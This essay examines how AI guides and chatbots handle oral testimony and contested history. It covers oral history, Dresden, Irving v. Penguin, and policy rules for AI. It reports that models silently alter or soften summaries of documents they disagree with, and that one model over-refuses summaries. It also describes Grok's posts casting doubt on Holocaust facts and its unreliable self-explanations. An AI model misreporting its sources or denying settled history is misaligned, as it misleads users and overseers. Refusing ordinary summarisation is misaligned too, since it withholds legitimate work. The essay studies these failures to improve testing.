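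Portelli mainly argues that the mistake about the date is too widespread and consistent to come from individual bad memories. That makes random forgetting unlikely, but an ordinary mix-up could also have spread as people talked. In 1954 older workers were already telling new ones that Trastulli had died for their jobs. Somebody who learned the story that way could repeat it without any wounded pride of their own, so Portelli's reading is more convincing for the town as a whole than for any one speaker. It also depends on the documents, because nobody could have noticed the change without knowing the real date.

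### Correcting the witness or repeating the error

Suppose a student asks an archive assistant with access to Colombi's interview what she remembered about Trastulli's death. The assistant might answer, "Colombi recalls that police killed Trastulli in March 1949, during a protest against NATO." The answer describes the event correctly, but Colombi didn't say it. The assistant has corrected her account without saying so, and a student who wants to know how people in Terni remembered the death won't see the evidence.

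The assistant might instead answer, "Police killed Trastulli during the protests over layoffs in the early 1950s." It would then be repeating her error as fact, much as Butera did. The answer matches the interview but is factually inaccurate, and the student has no reason to suspect a problem.

A better answer is only slightly longer. It could read, "Colombi places Trastulli's death in the protests over layoffs, around 1952 or 1953. Press and court records date it to 17 March 1949, during a protest against NATO. Many other workers in Terni moved it to the later protests." This answer is faithful to Colombi and accurate about the event, because the student can see where each date comes from.

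The assistant's wording should not imply which account is correct. "Colombi claims" followed by "the records prove" would make her sound dishonest, while "places" and "date" are neutral enough. The assistant should also attribute claims taken from documents, especially where the documents conflict. If the student asks who fired first, it should present the story about shots from nearby buildings as the police version. It should also attribute the explanation about wounded dignity to Portelli, since Colombi never gave that as her reason.

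Testimony and records sometimes only appear to conflict. If the woman in the logging town said her parents built their cabin in 1921, the 1922 tax rolls wouldn't contradict her, because they show only that the household was there by 1922.

### How often models override a document

A language model may silently correct a source even when nobody has asked it to check the facts. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 940 pairs of short documents that each presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. One document in each pair made a claim that models generally accept, and the other used the same wording for a claim that they reject, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth. Each model had to summarize each document in one sentence. The model's score, the FaithGap, is the percentage of accepted claims it reported faithfully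 minus the percentage of rejected claims it reported faithfully. A score of zero would mean that the model's own view made no difference.

A model judge graded the summaries. On a sample of 100, its verdicts of faithful or unfaithful always matched the majority of five human annotators.

The researchers tested 22 model versions from eight families. When given a plain request for a summary, all of them were less faithful to documents they disagreed with, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and reported only 66.7% of the conflicting documents as written. In some families, larger models had larger gaps. The gap for Llama 3.1 was 7.2 points in the 8-billion-parameter version and 26.1 points in the 70-billion-parameter version.

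Some summaries softened the document, for instance by changing "confirmed" to "claims". Others presented the opposite claim as the study's finding. One version of the Tulu 3 model did this with 46.9% of the documents containing harmful or prejudiced claims. Claude refused to write a summary 46.6% of the time for the same documents, which is unhelpful, but a reader would at least notice it.

The gap grew most during direct preference optimisation, a training stage in which developers train a model on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one in each pair. For the largest Tulu 3 model, the gap rose from 4.2 to 31.2 points at this stage. Zahraei and colleagues suspect that models learned from the preferred answers to avoid passing on false or harmful claims, even in a summary. When they retrained a smaller version on pairs that favoured faithful summaries, its gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.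 They did not test whether the retraining made the model less safe or less capable in other ways.

They also tried instructing the models to report only what the document stated and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgement. The table gives the percentage of faithful summaries with and without this instruction, for documents that conflicted with the models' beliefs. The false factual claims are the closest match to a wrong date, but there were only 52.

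| Model | False factual claims, plain request | False factual claims, with instruction | All conflicting documents, plain request | All conflicting documents, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 66.7% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.1% | 96.2% | 78.6% | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.8% | 92.3% | 83.2% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.2% | 82.7% | 69.6% | 86.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.8% | 86.5% | 86.7% | 80.1% |

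Across the 15 models given the instruction, the median improvement was 8.8 points, but a few models got worse. Gemma 3 12B had often summarised a prejudiced claim faithfully and then added a separate note that it was false. The instruction banned such notes, and the model's faithfulness on those documents fell by 26.3 points. A museum that gives its guide a similar instruction could lose the guide's sentence with the documented date. The museum would do better to ask for the witness's account first and any conflicting evidence separately.

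Asking a model to reason before answering was no remedy either. It widened the gap for Llama 3.1 70B from 26.1 to 40.7 points.

If these results carry over to testimony, an assistant that has learned that Trastulli died in 1949 may well report that Colombi gave that date. Zahraei and colleagues found that models override a source mainly when they are confident in a different answer. A model would have little information with which to correct a witness to an obscure event, so it would probably repeat her error. Tests should therefore include both famous and local events.

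The study's own historical documents were part of a control group of contested subjects, on which models were more faithful. With a plain request, every model was at least 86.6% faithful to this group. But the group combined moral judgements and open scientific questions with the claim that the Armenian genocide is a disputed exaggeration, so the average does not measure how models treat any one kind of history. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned first, it was faithful to only 30.7% of the control documents that made the opposing claims.

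The scoring also needs changing before anyone applies it to testimony. Zahraei and colleagues count "according to the document" as unfaithful because their documents present each claim as an established finding. In a summary of an interview, such a phrase is usually correct. They do accept a faithful summary followed by a separate disclaimer, which is roughly the form of the better answer about Colombi.

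The study did not test interviews, translation, conversations or several documents at once, all of which an archive assistant may have to handle. Its most informal material was 328 Reddit posts containing health misinformation. Given a plain request, seven models summarised between 37.2% and 45.7% of these posts unfaithfully, mostly by softening the claims and almost never by reversing them. Models may soften testimony in the same way, turning "I saw" into "she alleges". The study has no results for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which returned empty or broken output when tested.

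### Language models in testimony archives

Researchers already use language models to sort collections that are too large for anyone to read closely. In *Large Language Models for Oral History Understanding*, Cherukuri, Moses and colleagues (2025) worked with 1,002 interviews from Densho, an archive about the US government's incarceration of Japanese Americans in the Second World War. They labelled 558 sentences from 15 people by topic, such as life during incarceration or military service, and by sentiment (positive, neutral or negative). They compared the models' labels with their own, using a score that penalises both wrong labels and missed ones. GPT-4o scored highest on topics, with 88.7%, and Llama scored highest on sentiment, with 82.9%. The researchers later labelled 92,191 sentences automatically.

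Topic labels this good would help a reader find the passages about a particular camp. The sentiment labels are riskier because, as Cherukuri and colleagues point out, speakers in these interviews may express emotion quietly and leave much of their meaning implicit. A woman who says the camp food was "not so bad" could be praising it, being polite or declining to discuss it. The test sentences were also easier than the archive as a whole, because an annotator selected them for clarity and relevance.

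The researchers removed the interviewers' questions from the full collection to focus on the speakers' own stories. That makes sense for counting topics, but not for retelling what someone said. Colombi's remark about dying for peace was a reply to Portelli's correction. Without his question, a reader could take her remark as her own account of why Trastulli was marching, when she was doubting it.

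The interviewer also affects what a speaker talks about. A man may never mention his wife's arrest because nobody asked about it, and a summary that omits the questions can make his silence look like a choice.

Holocaust collections raise a related problem of tone. In *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues, 2026), Todd Presner's research group at the University of California, Los Angeles, summarises its earlier work on how models narrate the Holocaust. The group found that models often got well-documented events right, but left out important information unpredictably, avoided politically charged words and steered towards hopeful lessons, using stock phrases such as "beacon of hope". The chapter gives no error rates, and it concerns general accounts rather than summaries of single interviews. Still, a model summarising an interview could turn a survivor's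 bitter closing words into a message about resilience, and a checker who looked only at names and dates would miss the change.

Many people may never go past a chatbot's summary. Robert Ehrenreich and Michael Haley Goldman, writing in the same collection, report that the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's online encyclopedia received far more visits from ChatGPT in 2025 than in 2024, but they cannot tell how many other people read only the summary.

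### What summaries leave out

A summary usually starts from a transcript, which has already lost a good deal of what the recording contains. Portelli treats the recording as the real document and compares studying a transcript in its place to studying art from photographs. Transcribers add punctuation, which rarely follows the speaker's pauses. Regular pauses tend to make speech sound like an explanation, while irregular ones bring out its emotion. The same person may shift between these rhythms as the subject changes.

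Dialect carries information too. Gaetano Bordoni, a Communist from Rome, spoke about his family and neighbourhood in dialect, but moved towards standard Italian when showing loyalty to the party. Portelli takes this as a sign that Bordoni accepted the party's decisions while keeping them separate from his own experience. An English summary would lose this difference, and an Italian one could too if the model standardised the grammar.

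Silence is even harder to retell, because a summary normally reports only what people say. Some of Portelli's speakers remembered sabotage but avoided talking about it, because they or their organisations had since come to disapprove of it. A summary could record that the interviewer asked about sabotage and the speaker changed the subject, which is more useful than leaving the topic out.

A model that works from audio can detect a pause but cannot safely explain it. Portelli warns that a speaker may slow down for emphasis or out of doubt, and that there is no fixed rule for distinguishing the two. The summary should therefore note a long hesitation where it might matter and let the reader listen to it. To check this, a tester needs the recording and the interviewer's questions as well as the transcript, because comparing the summary only with a cleaned-up transcript would miss whatever the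 cleaning removed.

### How historians weigh an oral tradition

An oral tradition has no surviving witnesses to question. Jan Vansina, a Belgian historian of Central Africa, explained how to handle such sources in *Oral Tradition as History* (1985). He begins with the chain of transmission. A historian should find out who told the story to whom, whether it goes back to an eyewitness, and whether the community trained particular people to keep it. Several matching versions add little evidence if all the tellers learned the story from the same person or read the same book. In the logging town, three elders who tell the flood story the same way may amount to one source.

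Vansina also notes that a recording captures one performance, by one person to one audience, and that the teller may lengthen, shorten or adapt it for the occasion. Historians therefore compare several tellings. A song or poem that people learn by heart can preserve old wording, while a prose story usually keeps its plot better than its words. A guide that stores a single recording as "the" tradition leaves out this variation. It should give the teller's name and the date, provided the community has agreed to share them.

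Chronology is the weakest part of oral tradition. Traditions often preserve the order of events but seldom calendar dates. They also tend to telescope time, as when tellers drop unimportant rulers from a list, merge two people into one or credit a founder with several generations' work. Vansina also described a "floating gap" between recent generations and a community's origins. Communities often know a lot about both but very little about the time between, and the gap moves forward as new generations arrive. If the fishing community names five generations between the ancestor and today's elders, multiplying by 25 years would give a date for the flood that looks precise but could be wrong by centuries.

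The historian W.G. Clarence-Smith went much further, arguing that traditions are so shaped by the present, so selective and so lacking in dates that historians should reject them. Vansina's *For Oral Tradition (But Not Against Braudel)* is a reply to him. Rejecting sources for being selective would also rule out written records, such as the logging company's papers. But traditions do change to suit the present, and researchers can sometimes observe the change as it happens.

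*The Consequences of Literacy* (Goody and Watt, 1963) describes one such case from Gonja, a kingdom in northern Ghana. In the story British officials wrote down around 1900, the kingdom's founder had seven sons, each of whom had founded one of its seven divisions. Two divisions then disappeared through political changes. When researchers recorded the story again some sixty years later, the founder had five sons. The later version matched the divisions that existed when it was recorded but was a poor guide to the kingdom's past. The earlier version may not have been accurate either, since seven sons also matched the divisions of 1900.

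Inuit accounts of the Franklin expedition held up much better. Sir John Franklin took two British ships, HMS *Erebus* and HMS *Terror*, into the Arctic in 1845, and none of the 129 men who went on with them returned. In 1854 Inuit told the explorer John Rae that starving survivors had resorted to cannibalism. Charles Dickens attacked the story in print and questioned whether Inuit witnesses were credible. Archaeologists later found cut marks on the sailors' bones that supported the accounts. Inuit also told searchers in the 1860s and 1870s that one of the ships had sunk west of the Adelaide Peninsula, far south of where the crews had first abandoned them. A search led by Parks Canada found *Erebus* in that area in 2014.

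Vansina's rules help explain the difference. Some of the Inuit speakers had been aboard the ship or had talked with people who had, and outsiders wrote their accounts down within a few decades. The accounts also concerned a place rather than a date, and nobody's right to rule depended on them, whereas in Gonja a claim to high office rested on descent from one of the sons.

The Franklin case therefore does not quite prove that word of mouth can keep a location accurate for 170 years. People in the region kept telling these stories, but modern searchers also had the explorers' notes. The discovery of *Terror* in 2016 came from living memory, after Sammy Kogvik, an Inuk from Gjoa Haven, told a search team that he had once seen what looked like a mast sticking out of the sea ice.

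### How Canadian courts treat oral evidence

Canadian judges have had to decide how much such accounts can prove when land and legal rights depend on them. In *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia*, hereditary chiefs of the Gitksan and Wet'suwet'en peoples claimed about 58,000 square kilometres of the province. Their evidence included formal oral histories that their houses and clans own and recite at feasts. The trial judge admitted these histories but gave them no independent weight, partly because they mixed fact with belief and did not seem literally true.

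In 1997 the Supreme Court of Canada held that the trial judge had made an error. Chief Justice Antonio Lamer wrote that courts must adapt the rules of evidence and place oral histories "on an equal footing" with historical documents. He reasoned that if judges rejected oral histories for features they all share, Indigenous peoples without written records could never prove anything with them. The court ordered a new trial, without finding that the chiefs' histories were true or that the chiefs owned the land.

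*Mitchell v. M.N.R.* (2001) showed the limits of the principle. Michael Mitchell, a Mohawk grand chief from Akwesasne, refused to pay duty on goods he had brought across the St Lawrence River from the United States. He argued that his people had an Aboriginal right to bring goods across for trade. The Supreme Court accepted him as a credible source of his community's history, in which he had trained since childhood, but ruled against him because the evidence that Mohawks had traded northwards across the river before Europeans arrived was too weak. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote that courts must not undervalue oral evidence, but must not give it more weight than it can reasonably support.

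The two rulings are compatible, because a court can consider a source on an equal footing with other evidence and still decide how much it proves on a particular point. A guide's makers can do the same. In the logging town, the tradition is strong evidence that the fishing community regards the river mouth as its ancestral home. Together with the excavation, it supports settlement long before 1922, but it is weak evidence for the year of the flood.

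A guide can tell visitors that the community's tradition describes a flood, that nobody has yet found physical traces of it, and that no one has shown it didn't happen. The guide doesn't have to decide whether the flood happened, unlike a court, which must reach a verdict and rules against whoever carries the burden of proof when the evidence is thin.

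## Separating open disputes from distortion

A guide can leave open whether the flood happened because no evidence settles it. If it treated every disputed claim that way, people could make a well-documented event look doubtful just by disputing it. The guide's makers therefore need to know why people disagree about a claim before the guide narrates it.

Evidence settles some claims, even if many people reject them. Other claims are open because competent historians who know the sources still disagree, or because the sources are too limited to support an answer. A third kind of disagreement is about values or meaning, and no new document would resolve it.

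### How to sort a claim

The makers can sort each claim in four steps.

1. Split the sentence into separate claims. "The pointless bombing of Dresden killed 25,000 people" gives a death toll and also passes a judgement on the bombing.
2. Ask what evidence could show each claim to be wrong. If people could agree on every document and figure and still disagree about the claim, it concerns values or meaning.
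3. If evidence could decide the matter, check whether it does. The case is strong when independent kinds of evidence agree, such as burial records, official reports and testimony, and when historians with different politics reach the same result. The claim is open if a competent historian can account for the main evidence and still reach another answer.
4. Record the decision, its date, the reasons for it and what discovery would change it.

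A view's popularity doesn't matter in the third step, and neither does its novelty, since historians revise accepted accounts all the time. According to the US National Endowment for the Humanities essay *All History Is Revisionist History*, revision has helped conservative arguments as often as liberal ones. A historian who challenges a settled claim still has to explain the old evidence as well as the new.

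Explanations need more caution than dates or names. *Bound to Happen* (Mukharji and Zeckhauser, 2019) argues that historians, writing with hindsight, often underestimate how uncertain an outcome was. Evidence may establish that a strike failed but not whether it could have succeeded.

A guide should state a settled claim plainly, with its source and any margin of error, and without hedges such as "some people say". For an open claim, it should give the main answers and the evidence for each, with more space for the better-supported ones. For a disagreement about values, it should say who holds each view and why, without choosing between them. It should still correct any factual error that a view relies on. There is a separate problem of who has the authority to decide which type a claim belongs to.

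### Sorting the bombing of Dresden

British and American aircraft bombed Dresden, in eastern Germany, between 13 and 15 February 1945. The death toll was an open question for years until new evidence settled it. A forged copy of a German order of the day put the possible toll at 250,000. David Irving, a British writer on Nazi Germany, called the document spurious in 1963, but after obtaining a copy the next year he told his German publisher that it was genuine. Two official reports that came to light later put the toll at about 25,000. In the libel judgment *Irving v. Penguin Books Limited*, Gray (2000) concluded that any dispassionate historian would have taken those reports as proof of the forgery. Gray gave Irving credit for writing to *The Times* about the lower figure, but Irving was still quoting 100,000 deaths or more in the 1990s.

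In 1963 a careful writer could have described the death toll from the bombing of Dresden as unsettled. In 2010 a commission of historians appointed by the city concluded that the raids had killed at most 25,000 people, so a guide that described the toll as unsettled now would be wrong.

| Claim | Kind | What a guide should say |
|---|---|---|
| The raids killed about 25,000 people | Settled, within a margin | Give the figure and the records behind it |
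| The raids killed 250,000 people | Settled as false | If a visitor raises the figure, explain that it comes from a forgery |
| Soviet commanders asked the Allies to bomb Dresden by name | Open | Their written request at the Yalta conference named Berlin and Leipzig, but a British interpreter later remembered them naming Dresden too |
| The raids did much to help the Soviet advance | Open | Dresden had war industries and a major rail junction, and historians disagree about how much the raids disrupted them |
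| The raids were morally wrong | Values | Explain the main arguments on each side and who makes them |
| The city should remember its dead mainly as victims of the Allies | Meaning | Attribute the view, and describe other ways in which people in Dresden mark the anniversary |

"Dresden was a war crime" belongs in several rows at once because it depends on what the planners intended, what the law prohibited in 1945 and how far people think a law should bind a country fighting Nazi Germany. The planners' intent is partly a matter of evidence. In March 1945 Winston Churchill drafted a minute that described the bombing of German cities as "increasing the terror, though under other pretexts". He withdrew it after the air staff objected and signed a milder version. Historians still disagree about how much weight to give the draft.

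A guide that corrects the death toll at Dresden takes no side on whether the raids were justified. Many people condemn the raids without exaggerating the toll. But the figure of 250,000 is politically useful because it makes the bombing look comparable to the Holocaust. Gray found that Irving's inflated numbers allowed him to make that comparison.

### Where dispute becomes denial

The Dresden figures were one part of a larger case. In *Denying the Holocaust*, the American historian Deborah Lipstadt wrote that Irving bent historical evidence to fit his politics. He sued her and her publisher, Penguin, in England, where libel law required them to prove that her accusations were true. Schneider (2001), in *Past Imperfect*, reports that Penguin spent £2.5 million on the research, including a team of historians who checked Irving's books against his sources. Irving lost in April 2000, and the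 following year the Court of Appeal refused him permission to appeal (Lord Justice Pill, *Appeal*).

Gray insisted that deciding what had happened in Nazi Germany was a task for historians. He was judging whether Irving had treated the available evidence as an objective or, as he once put it, "conscientious" historian would. He admitted that the distinction was a fine one. To decide whether Irving had ignored the evidence for gas chambers at Auschwitz, for instance, he had to judge how strong that evidence was.

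Schneider, who prefers the name "conscientious historian" for the standard, drew seven duties from Gray's criticisms and from a report by the historian Richard Evans, an expert witness for Lipstadt. Gray himself never set out the standard as a list. The table sets each duty beside one of Gray's findings and an equivalent fault in an invented AI guide.

| Duty | What Irving did | Equivalent fault in a guide |
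|---|---|---|
| Treat sources with appropriate caution | Relied on what Hitler's adjutants told him many years later, even against documents from the time | Repeats a company's own account of a strike as fact |
| Consider contrary evidence | Left out a telegram and a message suggesting that Hitler approved of the anti-Jewish violence of November 1938 | Retrieves five documents and ignores the two that disagree |
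| Be even-handed | Accepted a general's report of an order against mass shootings, but ignored his statement that it covered only shootings "on that scale" | Demands documents from one community and accepts anecdotes from another |
| Mark speculation clearly | Called a doubtful inference "incontrovertible evidence" | Adds an invented motive in the same tone as a documented date |
| Avoid mistranslation and misleading cuts | Quoted foreign minister Ribbentrop's belief that Hitler did not order the killing of the Jews, but cut his next remark, that Hitler at least knew of it | Summarises the first half of a witness's answer and drops the second |
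| Weigh the authenticity of all accounts | Dismissed a letter about the Auschwitz ovens as a forgery, but accepted an undated, unsigned note that favoured Hitler | Questions the authorship of only the documents that embarrass the museum's founder |
| Consider the motives of people in the past | Cited a committed Nazi's claim that Jews committed a large share of frauds, with no warning about its source | Quotes a police statement about a shooting without saying who wrote it |

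Irving's treatment of one telephone note combined several of these faults. On 30 November 1941, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, phoned his subordinate Reinhard Heydrich from Hitler's headquarters at 1.30 p.m. His note of the call reads, in translation, "Jew-transport from Berlin. No liquidation." A trainload of Jews reached Riga that day, and their captors massacred them on arrival despite the instruction.

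In the 1977 edition of *Hitler's War*, Irving wrote that Himmler had been "summoned" to Hitler's headquarters and "obliged" to phone through an order against liquidating Jews. He presented Himmler's note of the call as proof that Hitler had banned the killing of Jews in general. To reach that conclusion, he had to read one transport as many, ignore the words "from Berlin" and attribute the order to Hitler, whom the note does not mention. Himmler's appointment diary suggests he did not meet Hitler until lunch, after the call.

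Irving also misread Himmler's log for the next day, taking *haben* ("have") for *Juden* ("Jews"). The entry said that SS administrative leaders had to stay where they were, but in his version Jews were to stay, out of harm's way. He later conceded that both readings were wrong. By the mid-1980s he accepted that the note of 30 November concerned a single transport, but the 1991 edition of the book kept the error. In May 1998 he accepted on his website that he had been wrong about Hitler's part in the call, but he posted the claim again in August.

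Gray allowed that historians may speculate if they tell the reader they are doing so. A guide could therefore report Irving's theory without presenting it as a finding, by saying that Himmler's note forbade the killing of one transport from Berlin, that Irving attributed the order to Hitler, and that no evidence shows Himmler and Hitler spoke before the call.

Gray sided with Irving on some points. He found Himmler's note about a meeting in September 1942 hard to interpret because its language was consistent with both resettlement and extermination. He also thought Irving was entitled to discount a story that was at least third-hand and came from an opponent of Hitler. He held that questioning aspects of the Holocaust does not in itself make someone a denier. He called Irving one because Irving had repeatedly denied, against the evidence, that the gas chambers existed, and had dismissed the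 eyewitnesses as a group as liars or people with mental problems. A guide that treats every question about a document as denial would also fail Gray's standard, since some of those questions are open.

### Applying the standard to a model

Lipstadt had accused Irving of distorting history on purpose, so Gray had to decide whether Irving had, judged objectively, misrepresented the evidence and whether he had done so deliberately. On the question of intent, Gray considered Irving's speeches, diaries, political associates and answers in cross-examination. Irving said, for example, that he had left out one witness's mention of an order from Hitler because it "would bore the pants off an audience".

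A language model has no diary or political associates that a tester could check to learn why it left something out. The model will generate a plausible reason when asked, but that reason may have nothing to do with what caused the omission.

Testers can still use the first half of Gray's test, and one argument from the second. All of Irving's significant errors tended to favour Hitler, and Gray reasoned that honest mistakes would not be so consistent. A tester can ask a guide many questions and check whether its errors favour one side. A guide that dates some strikes too early and others too late is unreliable. If a guide always understates the company's part in the violence, the cause may be an archive full of company papers, the model's training or the operator's instructions. Visitors get a slanted account in each case, so the guide's makers need to fix it without waiting for proof of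 intent.

A tester can also draw a fairer sample than the one at the trial by selecting questions at random and publishing every result. Lipstadt's side chose the 19 examples of Irving's treatment of Hitler that Gray examined. Checking the answers is still expensive, though. Schneider calls the cost of re-examining Irving's sources impractically high, and an AI guide can produce more text in a week than Irving did in his career.

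A standard for conduct also excuses some errors that matter to the public. Gray did not blame Irving for leaving out one piece of testimony because he was not persuaded that Irving had known about it. For a guide with retrieval, the log shows which documents the model received, so a tester can separate a failed search from a misused source, though the visitor gets the same wrong answer either way. For a chatbot that answers from its training alone, nobody can reliably say what evidence it had.

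Martin (2018), writing about historians as expert witnesses in US courts, warns that a historian who mishandles contrary evidence becomes an advocate instead of an adviser. A user can push a chatbot into the same role by asking for the best case that Dresden's death toll was 250,000. The chatbot could usefully explain how the forgery persuaded people, but a persuasive essay that omitted the forgery would be a distortion, even though the user requested it.

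### When every sentence is true

An account can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. One way is sanitisation, the omission or softening of core facts. For example, "Dresden suffered heavy damage in February 1945" leaves out the dead if it is the whole answer to a question about the bombing. False balance can consist of true sentences too, as in "Official reports put the toll at 25,000, while other writers have put it above 100,000." To measure how often models do either, a tester first needs a way to tell an unfair selection of facts from an ordinary one.

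Maza writes in *Facts or Fictions* that from the 1880s to the mid-20th century, many, perhaps most, historians in Europe and America believed they could study the past wholly free of bias. She quotes Peter Novick's definition of their ideal, which included sharp separations between fact and value and between history and fiction.

The American historian Hayden White attacked the separation of history from fiction. In *Metahistory* (1973) and later essays, he argued that events do not come in the form of a story. Historians decide where to begin, where to end and whom to follow, so they can turn the same events into a tragedy, a comedy, a romance or a satire.

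Two accounts of the Dresden raids can both be accurate in every detail yet tell different stories, and no document establishes which is the story of Dresden. A story that opens with families celebrating carnival on 13 February and ends in the ruins is a tragedy. Victor Klemperer, a Jewish scholar, spent part of that day delivering deportation notices to some of the last Jews in the city. He removed his yellow star during the raid and escaped in the confusion, so a story that follows him is about survival.

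C. Behan McCullagh, an Australian philosopher of history, agreed that historians have to select but held that some selections are unfair. He identified four common faults:

- Historians may misread or neglect evidence, as Irving did with the forged order.
- They may omit significant facts, so that the picture of their subject is unbalanced. A portrait of Dresden as a city of churches and porcelain would do this if it left out the arms factories.
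- They may use a general description that implies something false. "A precision attack on the railways" would suggest that the British had not aimed at the densely built old town.
- They may explain an event by some of its important causes and leave out others, for instance by attributing the raid to revenge alone.

White's challenge still applies, because somebody has to judge which facts are significant. But McCullagh's criteria narrow the question by tying fairness to an account's stated subject. A general answer to "Why did the Allies bomb Dresden?" has to mention the railway yards, for example, but a short talk on Klemperer's escape can leave them out.

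White later accepted, in a 1992 essay on narrating Nazism, that the facts would justify rejecting a comic or pastoral account of the Third Reich if its author meant it seriously. He and McCullagh still disagreed about how much the facts constrain a story. A tester doesn't need to resolve that disagreement, because under either position many accounts of Dresden are acceptable and a critic can reject some others.

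In practice, a model's answer usually gives one story without indicating that there are others. A visitor who asks what happened in Dresden may get the tragic version simply because it appears most often in the training text. The guide can reduce this problem by stating its scope, for example "This is an account of the raids and their victims", and offering to explain the military background or the persecution of the city's Jews.

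### Rules that developers and governments have written

Companies and governments have started to write rules of this kind for AI. OpenAI sets out its own in the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* summarised the approach as objectivity by default, with a willingness to explore any perspective. Under the objectivity rule, a model should describe significant views fairly and give them attention in proportion to the evidence for them, which would rule out equal time for the 250,000 figure.

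The rule is only a default, however. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists it among the user-level rules, which developers and users can override. A teacher can therefore ask for a one-sided speech for a classroom debate, a museum can set its own tone, and someone can ask for propaganda within the limits that other rules impose.

OpenAI has since refined the document. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) lists ways to limit the harm from errors, including expressing uncertainty and giving users the information to make their own decisions. In March 2026, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explained that the company does not want to adjudicate morality broadly through its models. An update on 18 August, announced in *Model Release Notes* (OpenAI, 2026), clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for history because questions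 often contain the distortion, as in "Why did the British kill 250,000 people in Dresden?"

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, comes closer to the three-way sorting. It asks Claude to give balanced information on genuinely contested questions, use neutral terms and generally keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. The constitution also warns against false balance, and says Claude should generally state clear evidence plainly even if some people won't like it.

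A US executive order of July 2025 set two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, called truth-seeking, requires models to prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second requires ideological neutrality, and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of an ideological dogma that models must not favour. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to obtain documents about each model and a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

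Supporters of the order point to Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 generated pictures of Vikings, popes and American founders with the wrong race or sex. Its developers had tuned it to show a diverse range of people and had made no exception for historical subjects. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, argued that the order does not require or forbid particular outputs and only stops companies from deliberately building in partisan judgements.

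Critics worry about who will decide what counts as accurate. Jim Secreto, a former Commerce Department official, called the use of federal contracts coercive and predicted that companies would censor themselves to keep government business. Contracts under the order can make a company pay for removing its model if the government ends the contract for a breach. Four months earlier, the same administration had ordered the removal of "improper ideology" from the Smithsonian museums, so a company might reasonably expect officials to interpret "historical accuracy" with that order in mind.

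The truth-seeking principle would suit a Dresden guide well, but an official enforcing it could treat a disagreement about the meaning of slavery or the founding of the United States as an error of fact. Agencies could guard against that by publishing every answer they object to, along with the evidence that contradicts it. If an agency could find no such evidence, its complaint would probably be about values.

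All three sets of rules distinguish well-evidenced facts from uncertain ones, but none gives a procedure for telling them apart in a particular case. OpenAI and Anthropic leave much of that judgment to the model, and the federal order leaves it to the company and the purchasing agency.

### Grok and the Holocaust

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, cast doubt on settled facts about the Holocaust at least twice in 2025. In May, one of its answers expressed scepticism about the figure of six million Jewish deaths "without primary evidence", on the grounds that people can manipulate numbers for political ends. Historians' estimates do range from a little over five million to about six million, but primary evidence is plentiful and includes the killers' own reports. One report from December 1942, which Gray discusses, recorded the "execution" of 363,112 Jews.

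xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's instructions on 14 May without authorisation. The company was explaining a different fault, in which Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. It was Grok's own posts that linked the Holocaust answer to the change, calling it a programming error and adding that academics still debate the exact figures. The first part is weak evidence, because a chatbot has no special access to the cause of its errors. The second part is true but misleading, since the academic debate is about the range and offers no support for doubting the scale of the killing. In response to the South Africa episode, xAI began to publish Grok's instructions so that outsiders could see changes.

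In November Grok went further, writing in French that the crematoria at Auschwitz-Birkenau had facilities designed for disinfecting against typhus with the pesticide Zyklon B, rather than for mass executions. Irving had made a similar argument at his trial. Gray accepted some of its premises: fumigation might explain the quantity of Zyklon B delivered to the camp, the construction documents contained little clear evidence of gas chambers, and some witnesses might have invented or exaggerated their accounts.

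Gray still rejected the conclusion, because different kinds of evidence supported one another. The 1942 redesign of one crematorium strongly suggested that living people were to walk down into the morgue to be gassed. A minute from that August referred to "bath-houses for special actions", and both survivors and camp officials described the killing. Gray concluded that no fair-minded historian would have serious cause to doubt that the gas chambers killed hundreds of thousands of Jews. Grok's answer presented the fumigation argument without this evidence. The chatbot later posted that the answer had been wrong.

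Holocaust denial is a crime in France, and Paris prosecutors added Grok's posts to an existing investigation of X. French police and Europol searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). The inquiry also covers sexualised images of women and children that Grok generated.

Musk did not appear when prosecutors summoned him for questioning on 20 April. On 7 May the Paris prosecutor opened a judicial investigation, led by investigating judges, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The prosecutor asked the judges to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino, and X's and xAI's corporate entities under formal investigation. Being placed under formal investigation is not a finding of guilt, and no court had ruled on the Holocaust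 posts by then.

The French judges can look for evidence of motive in any emails and internal records left by the people who wrote Grok's instructions and decided how to respond to its errors. No test of Grok's answers could supply this evidence, because Grok itself has no motives to examine.

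## Auditing an exhibition for omission: the Hashima case

To show that an account leaves out core facts, a tester needs a list, written beforehand, of the facts it should contain. Most histories have no such list. Japan supplied a short one in July 2015, when the World Heritage Committee was about to add 23 mines, shipyards and ironworks to the World Heritage List as the Sites of Japan's Meiji Industrial Revolution. Some of these sites had used the labour of Koreans, Chinese and Allied prisoners of war during the Second World War. South Korea, then a member of the Committee, opposed the listing until Japan agreed to acknowledge this.

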